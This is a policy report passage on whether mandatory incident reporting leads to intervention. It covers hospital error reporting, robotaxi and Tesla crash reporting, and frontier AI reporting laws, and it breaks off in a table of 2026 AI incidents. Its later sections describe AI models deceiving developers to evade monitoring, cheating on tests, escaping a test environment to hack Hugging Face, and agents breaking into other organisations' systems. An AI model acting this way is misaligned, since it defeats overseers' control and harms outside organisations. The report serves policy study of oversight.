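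None of these interview studies can show how large the effect is. People gave many other reasons for not reporting, including fear of blame, a lack of training and forms that were not available. A hospital that ignores reports may also punish the people who make them. None of the researchers introduced feedback in some wards but not others and then counted the reports.

The argument also applies less well to companies that report to a regulator. A nurse who reports a faulty pump usually wants it fixed and does not pay for the repair. A company that reports its own product may face a recall, the kind of cost that discourages reporting in Innes's model, so its managers may be happy to hear nothing back. Silence is more likely to discourage the engineers who found the fault and had to persuade those managers to report it.

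### An attempt to redesign the follow-up

Seferian and colleagues designed the SAFE Loop to fix several of these weaknesses. It asks nurses to focus on reporting one medication problem rather than to report more of everything. The nurses on a ward discuss which medication problems worry them most, and the ward's leaders choose one. The nurses learn to describe the circumstances that contributed to an incident, and for about three months they get reminders to report the chosen problem, especially near misses. A member of the team reviews the reports and interviews staff. The ward's leaders then agree on a plan to reduce the problem, and the nurses hear what the investigation found and what will change.

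The team first tried the idea in 2019 on two wards of Cedars-Sinai, a large academic hospital in Los Angeles, and piloted a revised version on a third ward between 2022 and 2023. The interviews took each nurse about 10 to 15 minutes. Nurses were enthusiastic, and the team completed every stage, including the plan and its distribution to staff.

The pilot shows that a hospital can use the SAFE Loop, but not that doing so makes patients safer. It had no comparison group, and the researchers chose wards with keen leaders in a hospital that had already won awards for its nursing. They have since randomly assigned 20 wards to the SAFE Loop or the usual system, a far stronger design than any other in this literature. Even a clear success in that trial would not show which part of the SAFE Loop was responsible, because it changes six things at once. An improvement in reporting could come from the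 feedback, but also from the training or the choice of a single target.

The design also addresses overload, because a ward that concentrates on one problem for three months can investigate nearly every report it receives about that problem. A more dangerous problem could appear in the meantime and get less attention, although Cedars-Sinai also keeps its ordinary reporting system running.

### Did the harm stop?

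The best evidence that a duty to report can help an authority find more victims comes from Western Australia, where reports and substantiated cases both rose and the authorities expanded their investigations. The American comparison suggests that extending the duty to everybody achieves little. Hospitals have recorded more events, but there is little sign that managers do more about them. The results seem to depend more on who reports and whether anyone has time to investigate than on whether the law compels the report.

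But a substantiated case may lead only to an offer of counselling, so it doesn't show that anyone stopped the harm. The researchers who measured harm, such as identity theft or workplace injuries, were mostly studying deterrence or the precautions victims take, and did not observe officials stopping harm. None of the researchers in this group followed reports of ongoing harm to see whether a new reporting duty made timely intervention more likely.

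Child protection agencies often keep records on the same child for years, so a researcher could check whether confirmed abuse recurred less after a new reporting law. The researcher would need a measure that does not depend on reporting, such as hospital admissions for injury or interviews with the same people as adults, because a reporting duty also makes repeat abuse more likely to be detected. A null result would be hard to interpret, since it could mean either that the reports were useless or that the agency ignored good ones. To tell these apart, someone would have to read a sample of the files and judge what an official could have done at the time, much as the inspectors general did for the FBI and OSHA.

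## Crash reports from automated vehicles

California began requiring companies testing automated vehicles to report collisions in 2014. Since June 2021, companies across the United States have had to report crashes of vehicles that software was driving or helping to drive. These are among the oldest mandatory incident reports on AI systems, and regulators have intervened often enough for us to follow several cases from the first incident to the outcome.

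### What companies must report

NHTSA, the agency that overlooked GM's ignition switch defect, imposed the reporting duty through a Standing General Order. It served the first version on 108 companies on 29 June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving on at least some roads. "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. Companies must report a crash only if the system was engaged at impact or in the 30 seconds before it.

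NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies with automated driving systems must also report within five days if any vehicle needs towing, and must report many lesser crashes monthly. The five days begin when the company hears of the crash from any source, even if it has not verified the account. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

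The amendment in force since 16 June 2025 extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. It also removed the requirement to report many minor collisions with damage of $1,000 or less, and driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the government should have strengthened the programme instead.

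In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, though it plans to make it a permanent regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects several requests to expand the order, on the grounds that reporting near misses would burden companies and independent verification would delay reports. NHTSA also argued that minor collisions had seldom given it anything to act on. The earlier triage arithmetic supports a higher reporting threshold for the same reason.

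### Thousands of reports, and nothing to divide them by

NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year, or about 26 a day, from roughly 110 companies, including updates to earlier reports. About 4,040 would concern driver assistance and 5,540 automated driving systems. This is a light load for an agency where one employee was screening about 330 consumer complaints a day in 2014.

There are fewer crashes than reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint, started with 3,773 reports on automated driving systems, covering crashes up to August 2026. Removing superseded versions, duplicates, parking-lot crashes and cases in which the system was not verifiably engaged left 2,668 distinct incidents. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counted 148 crashes of cars and other light vehicles with these systems in 2022 and 495 in 2024. In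 about 60% of crashes with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was standing still, so it was often not to blame.

Companies have put many more automated vehicles on the road and need not report their mileage, so a rise in crashes does not necessarily mean the software has become more dangerous. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had three times as many crashes in Los Angeles in 2025 as in 2024, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the order's data are therefore suitable for monitoring incidents but not for comparing risks. NHTSA largely agrees, describing the order as an early-warning mechanism, and it can demand mileage when it investigates. Missing mileage data matter less for stopping harm than for ranking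 companies, since one crash can reveal a fault that every vehicle in a fleet shares.

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect. A robotaxi operator has cameras and sensors on every vehicle, but most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. A company with better data connections may therefore report more crashes and look less safe. WHDH's *NHTSA releases Tesla Autopilot data as scrutiny mounts* reports that Tesla accounted for 273 of the first 367 driver-assistance crashes NHTSA disclosed, but Tesla's cars also sent back more data than most. Even Tesla missed many crashes, because its cars sent data automatically mainly when an air bag or similar device went off, as NHTSA found in 2024, and air bags inflate in only about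 18% of police-reported crashes.

The public sees less of these reports than NHTSA does, because companies can ask the agency to withhold the software version, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, October 2026) reported that Tesla had recorded its driver assistance as engaged in a crash that killed a man in another vehicle's path, but that the published details were redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) found similar gaps. These redactions make it hard for anyone outside NHTSA to judge whether it should have acted, though they do not stop the agency from acting.

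NHTSA depends on narratives that the companies write. Jang found 512 crashes in which a data field named a police agency, but in at least 237 of them the narrative never mentioned the police. An official who relied on the narratives would underestimate how many of these crashes were serious enough to involve the police.

### Tesla's driver assistance

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after identifying 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas using Autopilot or cruise control had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Most of these crashes happened before the reporting order, so the order did not prompt the investigation, though later reports under it added cases. NHTSA ultimately reviewed 956 crashes. It concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it linked foreseeable misuse of the system to at least 13 fatal crashes.

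In December 2023, 28 months after the investigation opened, Tesla recalled about two million cars. It disputed NHTSA's analysis but agreed to send out a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. Anyone counting interventions would have recorded the recall as a success in December 2023, whatever the second inquiry found.

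The clearest case of mandatory reports leading to an investigation involves Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation because of four reports, filed under the order, of Teslas crashing in poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, 17 months later, NHTSA moved the case to an "engineering analysis" of about 3.2 million vehicles, the stage that typically precedes a recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. By then the reports had led only to this more advanced investigation.

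NHTSA also found that Tesla had filed several reports months after the crash, when the rules generally allowed one to five days, and it opened an audit in August 2025, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. A delay of several months could hide a pattern while Tesla sells many thousands more cars. The four days that the 2025 amendment added matter little when an investigation lasts more than two years.

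### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Cruise was GM's robotaxi company. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said that the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing mainly that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented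 safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

Lawyers hired by Cruise found poor leadership but no proof that staff had intended to deceive regulators. They said employees had expected regulators to see what had happened by watching the video, and that a bad internet connection had interfered with the video. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid $500,000. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to another California regulator. These penalties were tiny for a business in which GM had invested billions, and the suspension cost Cruise far more. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024.

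This case is awkward evidence for mandatory reporting because the report reached NHTSA quickly but omitted the fact that most justified an intervention. The DMV learned that fact because the crash happened on a city street and involved other public agencies.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has usually acted before a regulator ordered it to. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it away. It was the second such incident there that month, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reported that Waymo restricted where its cars could drive and updated the whole fleet the same day, then began a recall on 24 April.

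Waymo had more trouble fixing a different fault. By June, its cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, told regulators, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July with new software. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely.

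On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways until the company could show that it had corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The fix to keep cars out of closed lanes was not yet ready (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

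According to Waymo, its cars did not hit anyone or anything in the November construction-zone incidents. The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it did not require Waymo to report them. A car that speeds past construction workers without touching them is a near miss, and NHTSA refused to add near misses to the order. It published that refusal eight days after several Waymos entered closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. NHTSA can learn of such events in other ways, including through manufacturers' separate legal duty to report safety defects. But an action rate calculated from the crash reports would leave out both the warnings and the reason for the recalls.

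### Does the power to suspend a permit explain the speed?

| Case | Starting point | Intervention | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Autopilot | Federal investigation opens, August 2021 | Recall, December 2023 | 28 months |
| Cruise, dragged pedestrian | Crash, 2 October 2023 | State suspends permits, 24 October | 22 days |
| Waymo, flooded roads | Second San Antonio incident, 20 April 2026 | Company restricts and updates its fleet | Same day |
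| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | New incursion, 5 November 2026 | State bans freeway driving, 11 November | 6 days |

At first sight, the table suggests that a regulator acts faster when it can suspend a permit than when it must first prove a defect. To force a recall, NHTSA must show that a defect poses an unreasonable risk, and the manufacturer can challenge that finding in court. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately, and the company must then show that its cars are safe. The DMV can therefore act on weaker evidence, such as a single report, as in the infusion pump example.

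But the cases differ in other ways. Cruise had fewer than 1,000 cars to recall and Tesla about two million. Tesla could blame inattentive drivers for the crashes, but a robotaxi has no driver. Waymo's flood recall went through the same federal system as Tesla's and took only four days, so the defect process can be fast. It may be slow mainly when the manufacturer disputes the defect. Waymo owns its cars and can update them overnight, so a recall costs it less. It also needs the DMV's goodwill, so the threat of suspension may have encouraged it to act even when nobody mentioned a permit.

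The DMV's dealings with Tesla offer a better test, because they involve the same regulator and a licence it could suspend. In July 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with names such as "Autopilot". It had to take the case to a hearing and did not reach a decision until December 2025. Tesla then avoided a suspension by changing its marketing. The comparison is imperfect because misleading advertising is less urgent than a car in a construction zone, but it suggests that being able to suspend a company's licence is not enough for a regulator to act quickly. The DMV acted within days or weeks only when it had stop power.

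The DMV did not act on the first warning, even though it had the power to stop the cars. The freeway ban took 177 days if we count from the incursions of 18 May rather than those of 5 November. For part of that time Waymo had itself paused freeway driving, and the DMV had reason to wait and see whether the June recall would work. The recall did not work, and the cars were back on freeways for months before the DMV ordered them off. The viral video may also have hastened the ban, much as the door plug's very public failure prompted the FAA to act.

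A quick suspension can also be a mistake. Jang cites an analysis by Teoh and colleagues in which Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas. If that advantage extends to freeways, a ban could send passengers into more dangerous vehicles. The DMV limited this risk by letting Waymo's service continue on ordinary streets. Rules it adopted in April 2026 allow such targeted restrictions, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

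### What carries over to frontier AI

A robotaxi fleet resembles a frontier AI model in that one company runs many copies of the same software. NHTSA's filing on the flood recall estimated that all 3,791 vehicles had the defect. One incident can therefore justify action on every copy, and the company can act within hours without waiting for customers. A mistaken fix spreads just as fast, as Waymo's return to the freeways showed, so a regulator needs to check the repair as well as order it.

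Frontier AI developers, like automated vehicle companies, also hold the logs of their own systems. Cruise's video and Tesla's crash data contained information that nobody else had, and when regulators did not get it, they were slow to act or badly informed. A frontier developer's logs will usually be harder to interpret than a video of a street.

The comparison with frontier AI is weakest on detection. A car crash leaves wreckage, injuries and witnesses, and police may write their own report. Even Waymo's near misses happened in front of construction workers and the Highway Patrol. An AI model that evades its developer's controls inside a data centre may leave no trace outside the company. If the developer omits the worst part from its report, as Cruise did, there may be no other agency to mention it.

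A physical impact is also much easier to define than dangerous behaviour by an AI model, and human driving provides a baseline for comparison that frontier AI lacks. Finally, the DMV could act quickly because Waymo and Cruise needed its permission to operate. A regulator can't suspend an AI developer's permit if the developer doesn't need one, though some legislators have proposed powers to shut down AI models.

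## What frontier AI reporting laws require and what powers they give

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report certain incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (OES). OES must review the reports, but the law gives it no power to halt an AI system. Unlike the state's rules for robotaxis, SB 53 also creates no permit that an official could suspend. As of July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, and members of Congress have proposed a federal one.

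### What each law requires

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

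A report to OES need only give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend its report but does not have to. The online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* also takes reports from the public, but OES is not required to review them.

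Under SB 53, only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face a fine for not reporting. Smaller developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced a 72-hour reporting deadline and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, and that the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

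The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a federal reporting duty with the same computing threshold as California's law. Developers would have to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. California's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that spent two months deciding whether an event met the definition could argue that its 15 days had not yet begun.

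Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

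The July version would also override state reporting rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it targets. Trahan's November outline would let states keep stronger rules, but she had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill details here come from the July version.

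In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay", a phrase that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes from the article. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, turns this into fixed deadlines:

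- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model's own escape with them
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Companies that sign must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The American laws have no comparable schedule of follow-up reports.

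| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident; three of the four kinds require harm | Same as California | Critical safety incident; one of the four kinds requires harm | Serious incident, which normally requires harm |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
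| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | OES; an appropriate authority in 24-hour cases | New York State | Under Secretary of Commerce; law enforcement in 24-hour cases | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
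| Required content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether use was internal | Little more than a date and brief summary | Date, reasons it qualifies, whether use was internal, and anything regulations add | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
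| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public records law | – | Only staff with a specific need may see reports | The Act's confidentiality rules apply |

A dash means the works cited above do not describe the provision. Illinois has no column because those works describe little of its law beyond the shared definition.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The state definition depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control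 of its developer or user.

There are four kinds of critical safety incident.

1. **Someone gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.** The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so whoever has them can run the model. A foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model, and the developer would have nothing to report under this heading until somebody was hurt. Even then it would have to connect the injury with the theft.
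2. **A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.** Arnold and Llerena read this as requiring harm on the scale described above. Suppose a model helps a terrorist make a chemical weapon that kills 40 people and seriously injures five. The total is below the threshold, and because the model did what its user wanted, the developer could say that it had not lost control of it either. It might therefore have no duty to report.
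3. **The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.** One injury is enough. But a model that copied itself to servers its developer could not reach would not qualify unless somebody was hurt. The law does not define loss of control.
4. **A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.** No harm is necessary. However, the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

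The 24-hour emergency deadline also depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. If thieves stole a model's weights and the developer learned that they planned to use them in an attack the following week, people would be in imminent danger. But the theft would not yet be a critical safety incident, because nobody had been hurt, so on a literal reading the deadline would not apply.

Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the provision on deception could apply. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have used every available means to complete their task without hiding anything. The provision excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but this test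 was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion arguably didn't apply. The provision also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought would be the hardest part to show. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report the incident to a state.

They mainly object that the definition requires a company to know in advance what a report is supposed to help officials find out. It may take an investigation to establish whether a model deceived its developer and whether the event points to greater danger. A company can therefore leave an incident unreported because nobody has yet done the investigation that would make it reportable. They also argue that a government would learn little it did not already know from a law that covers only mass casualties.

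A report made after harm has occurred can still help officials stop further harm. Police would not need a report to learn that 60 people had died after a cyberattack on hospitals, but they might need one to learn that an AI model had carried out the attack and was still running. Such a report cannot prevent the initial harm, which could be very large with a frontier model. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that prompt reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", but the law's definition of a reportable incident covers only some ongoing harm and misses most emerging risks.

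SB 53 has two other channels that may reveal a danger sooner. Large developers must send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The law also protects employees who manage these risks if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Such an employee could report an escaped model that had hurt nobody, even if the company had no duty to report it. But the employee may not be willing to speak up, and a quarterly summary may arrive too late.

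The FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control, so a developer would have to report either event within 72 hours even if it caused no harm. The EU's definition normally requires an incident to have led to harm, but that harm can include serious damage to property or the environment and breaches of fundamental rights (Agent Liability EU, *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting Deployer Guide*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be.

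### The case for a narrow definition

A narrow definition spares companies and officials work on minor events. Much of the industry's argument about cost concerns differences between states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said inconsistent rules could be particularly expensive for smaller businesses. CCIA has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, and Broadband Breakfast notes that it relies on CCIA's own assumptions.

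Filling in California's four items costs a frontier developer very little. Deciding whether an event qualifies may cost much more, because lawyers and engineers have to work out whether a model was deceptive and what its behaviour implies about catastrophic risk. A narrow definition with several disputed conditions can make that decision harder. For example, "someone stole the weights" is broader than "someone stole the weights and a person was injured as a result", but easier to apply.

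Uninformative reports are a more serious concern. Arnold and Llerena cite METR, an organisation that tests frontier models and found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If developers had to report every attempt, officials would receive many reports of behaviour they already knew about. The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control, so a cautious company might report each time a model under test left its permitted environment, however briefly.

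Takáts's condition for when a bank reports, applied to AI developers, shows how much the size of the fine matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that a report costs a developer $20,000 in staff time and that the authorities would discover 10% of the incidents it failed to report. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million, a developer that cared only about money would report an event if it had more than a 20% chance of qualifying as a reportable incident. Under the federal bill, a report 30 days overdue could cost $30 million, so the developer would report anything with more than about a 0.7% chance. Developers might therefore leave many borderline incidents unreported under California's law, but report many trivial ones under the federal bill unless regulations clarified the definition.

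A broad definition may also discourage testing, for the same reason that firms may audit themselves too little. The state laws partly avoid this by excluding deception that a test was designed to provoke. But the exclusion does not cover unexpected deception, such as when a model deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills. Arnold and Llerena accept that a company may skip risk assessments, or do them less rigorously, if the findings create a duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for them. They suggest minimum requirements for assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise reports. SB 53 requires large developers to follow a published safety framework, but each company writes its own.

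These arguments are good reasons to leave routine test failures out of the definition, but much weaker reasons to require an injury before a developer has to report stolen weights. Frontier models are unlikely to be stolen often enough to overwhelm an office with reports, and a company would not reduce its risk of theft by testing its models less.

### Who can order a stop

| Law or bill | Power to halt the system | Duty to pass the report on | What else the recipient does |
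|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None | None; OES and the Attorney General may forward reports | Reviews reports; publishes an anonymised summary each year from 2027 |
| New York and Illinois | None that Arnold and Llerena identify | – | New York's office publishes annual reports |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, but it belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, not the Under Secretary | To state attorneys general who opt in; none to the Secretary | Reviews reports; sends Congress and the President an anonymised summary each year from 2028 |
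| EU, Article 55 | The Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU | None in Article 55 | Can demand information and evaluate the model |
| EU, Article 73 (high-risk systems, postponed) | National authorities can restrict or withdraw a system | Must notify the Commission | Must take appropriate measures within seven days |

OES can keep a Californian report on file, publish a summary, or forward the report to someone with more authority, but SB 53 does not let it demand more details from the company. The Attorney General can seek a fine, including from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. A large developer whose framework promised to shut down a dangerous model could therefore be fined up to $1 million per violation if it did not, but SB 53 does not let the Attorney General order the shutdown. The law leaves other legal remedies intact, so a court might still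 halt a model on other grounds.

The same could happen to reports in the other two states. Arnold and Llerena warn that a report is of little use if it sits "inside a state agency with limited authority", and note that some state laws restrict what officials may share about companies' internal use of AI. They expect the federal government to lead on national security risks, so these restrictions could keep information from the officials most likely to act on it.

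The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The reports would go to a different official. An order could be partial, for example banning one use or one group of users, and would take effect as soon as the company received it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the company asked for a quick hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there, and the company could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

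The Under Secretary would have to review each developer's report, but the provisions on reporting include no duty to alert the Secretary to a dangerous one. The bill places that duty on independent verification organisations, which are licensed assessors that only the very largest developers would have to hire. To qualify as very large, a developer needs more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The shortest formal route from an incident to an order would be:

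1. The developer reports the incident within 72 hours.
2. The Under Secretary reviews the report and requires a special assessment.
3. The assessor concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and tells the Secretary within 72 hours.
4. The Secretary consults the Under Secretary and decides whether to issue an order.

The two fixed deadlines add up to six days, but the bill sets no time limit for the review, the assessor's conclusion or the Secretary's decision, so the process could take a week or several months. The Secretary need not wait for an assessor, and both officials would work in the same department, so a phone call might be enough in an obvious emergency, though the FBI's experience in the Larry Nassar case suggests that relying on a call would be unwise. The process also needs an office with staff who can judge the reports, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates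 Its Implementing Office* criticises how little the bill does to set one up.

The threshold for an order would also be much higher than for a report. If a developer lost control of a model that endangered ten people, it would have to report the incident, but the Secretary could not issue an emergency order unless the model threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. A threshold that high suits a long suspension of a major product better than a brief or partial restriction.

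A rival bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, includes a clearer duty to pass information on. According to PYMNTS, companies would have seven days to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. But Congress cannot order a company to stop without passing a law, so the duty would produce political pressure rather than a shutdown.

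The European Commission already has stronger powers than any of the American recipients. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from providers under Article 91 of the AI Act, as Mondaq explains. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, then require corrective measures or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Article 93, which covers these last steps, requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but does not expressly require one before the Commission restricts, withdraws or recalls a model. The Commission may therefore be able to take those steps before finishing an evaluation, although a company would probably contest that reading.

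Its fines are also large enough to influence a company's decision to report. A 3% fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. California's $1 million fine is far below the $500 million or more needed in the earlier example based on Innes's model.

However, taking a model off the European market does not stop its developer from running it in its own data centre. The models that hacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, and one of them had not been released. If the FRONTIER Act becomes law, an emergency order under it could cover internal use, which would make it better suited to this kind of incident.

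Only Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets a deadline for the recipient of a report to act. It covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment or medical devices. The guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* says providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and two for the most severe or widespread cases. The national authority then has seven days to take "appropriate measures", which may include restricting or withdrawing the system, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*. The authority decides which measures are appropriate, so it need not order a stop. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, but the National Law Review reported that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027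 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Even then, Article 73 will apply to a frontier model only when it is part of a high-risk system.

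## The frontier AI incidents of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers used or broke into other organisations' computer systems without their developers' authorisation. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Nobody is known to have been hurt. These were loss-of-control incidents, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot immediately restrain it. They are an imperfect test of the new reporting laws, because New York's and Illinois's were not yet in force and the EU could not enforce its own until 2 August.

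The table lists the five best-known cases in order of when the activity began. A dash means that the point cannot be determined from the accounts cited below.

| Incident | Activity | Discovered by | Victim told | Authority told | Made public | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic, late July | – | By 30 July | 30 July | Over before Anthropic found it |
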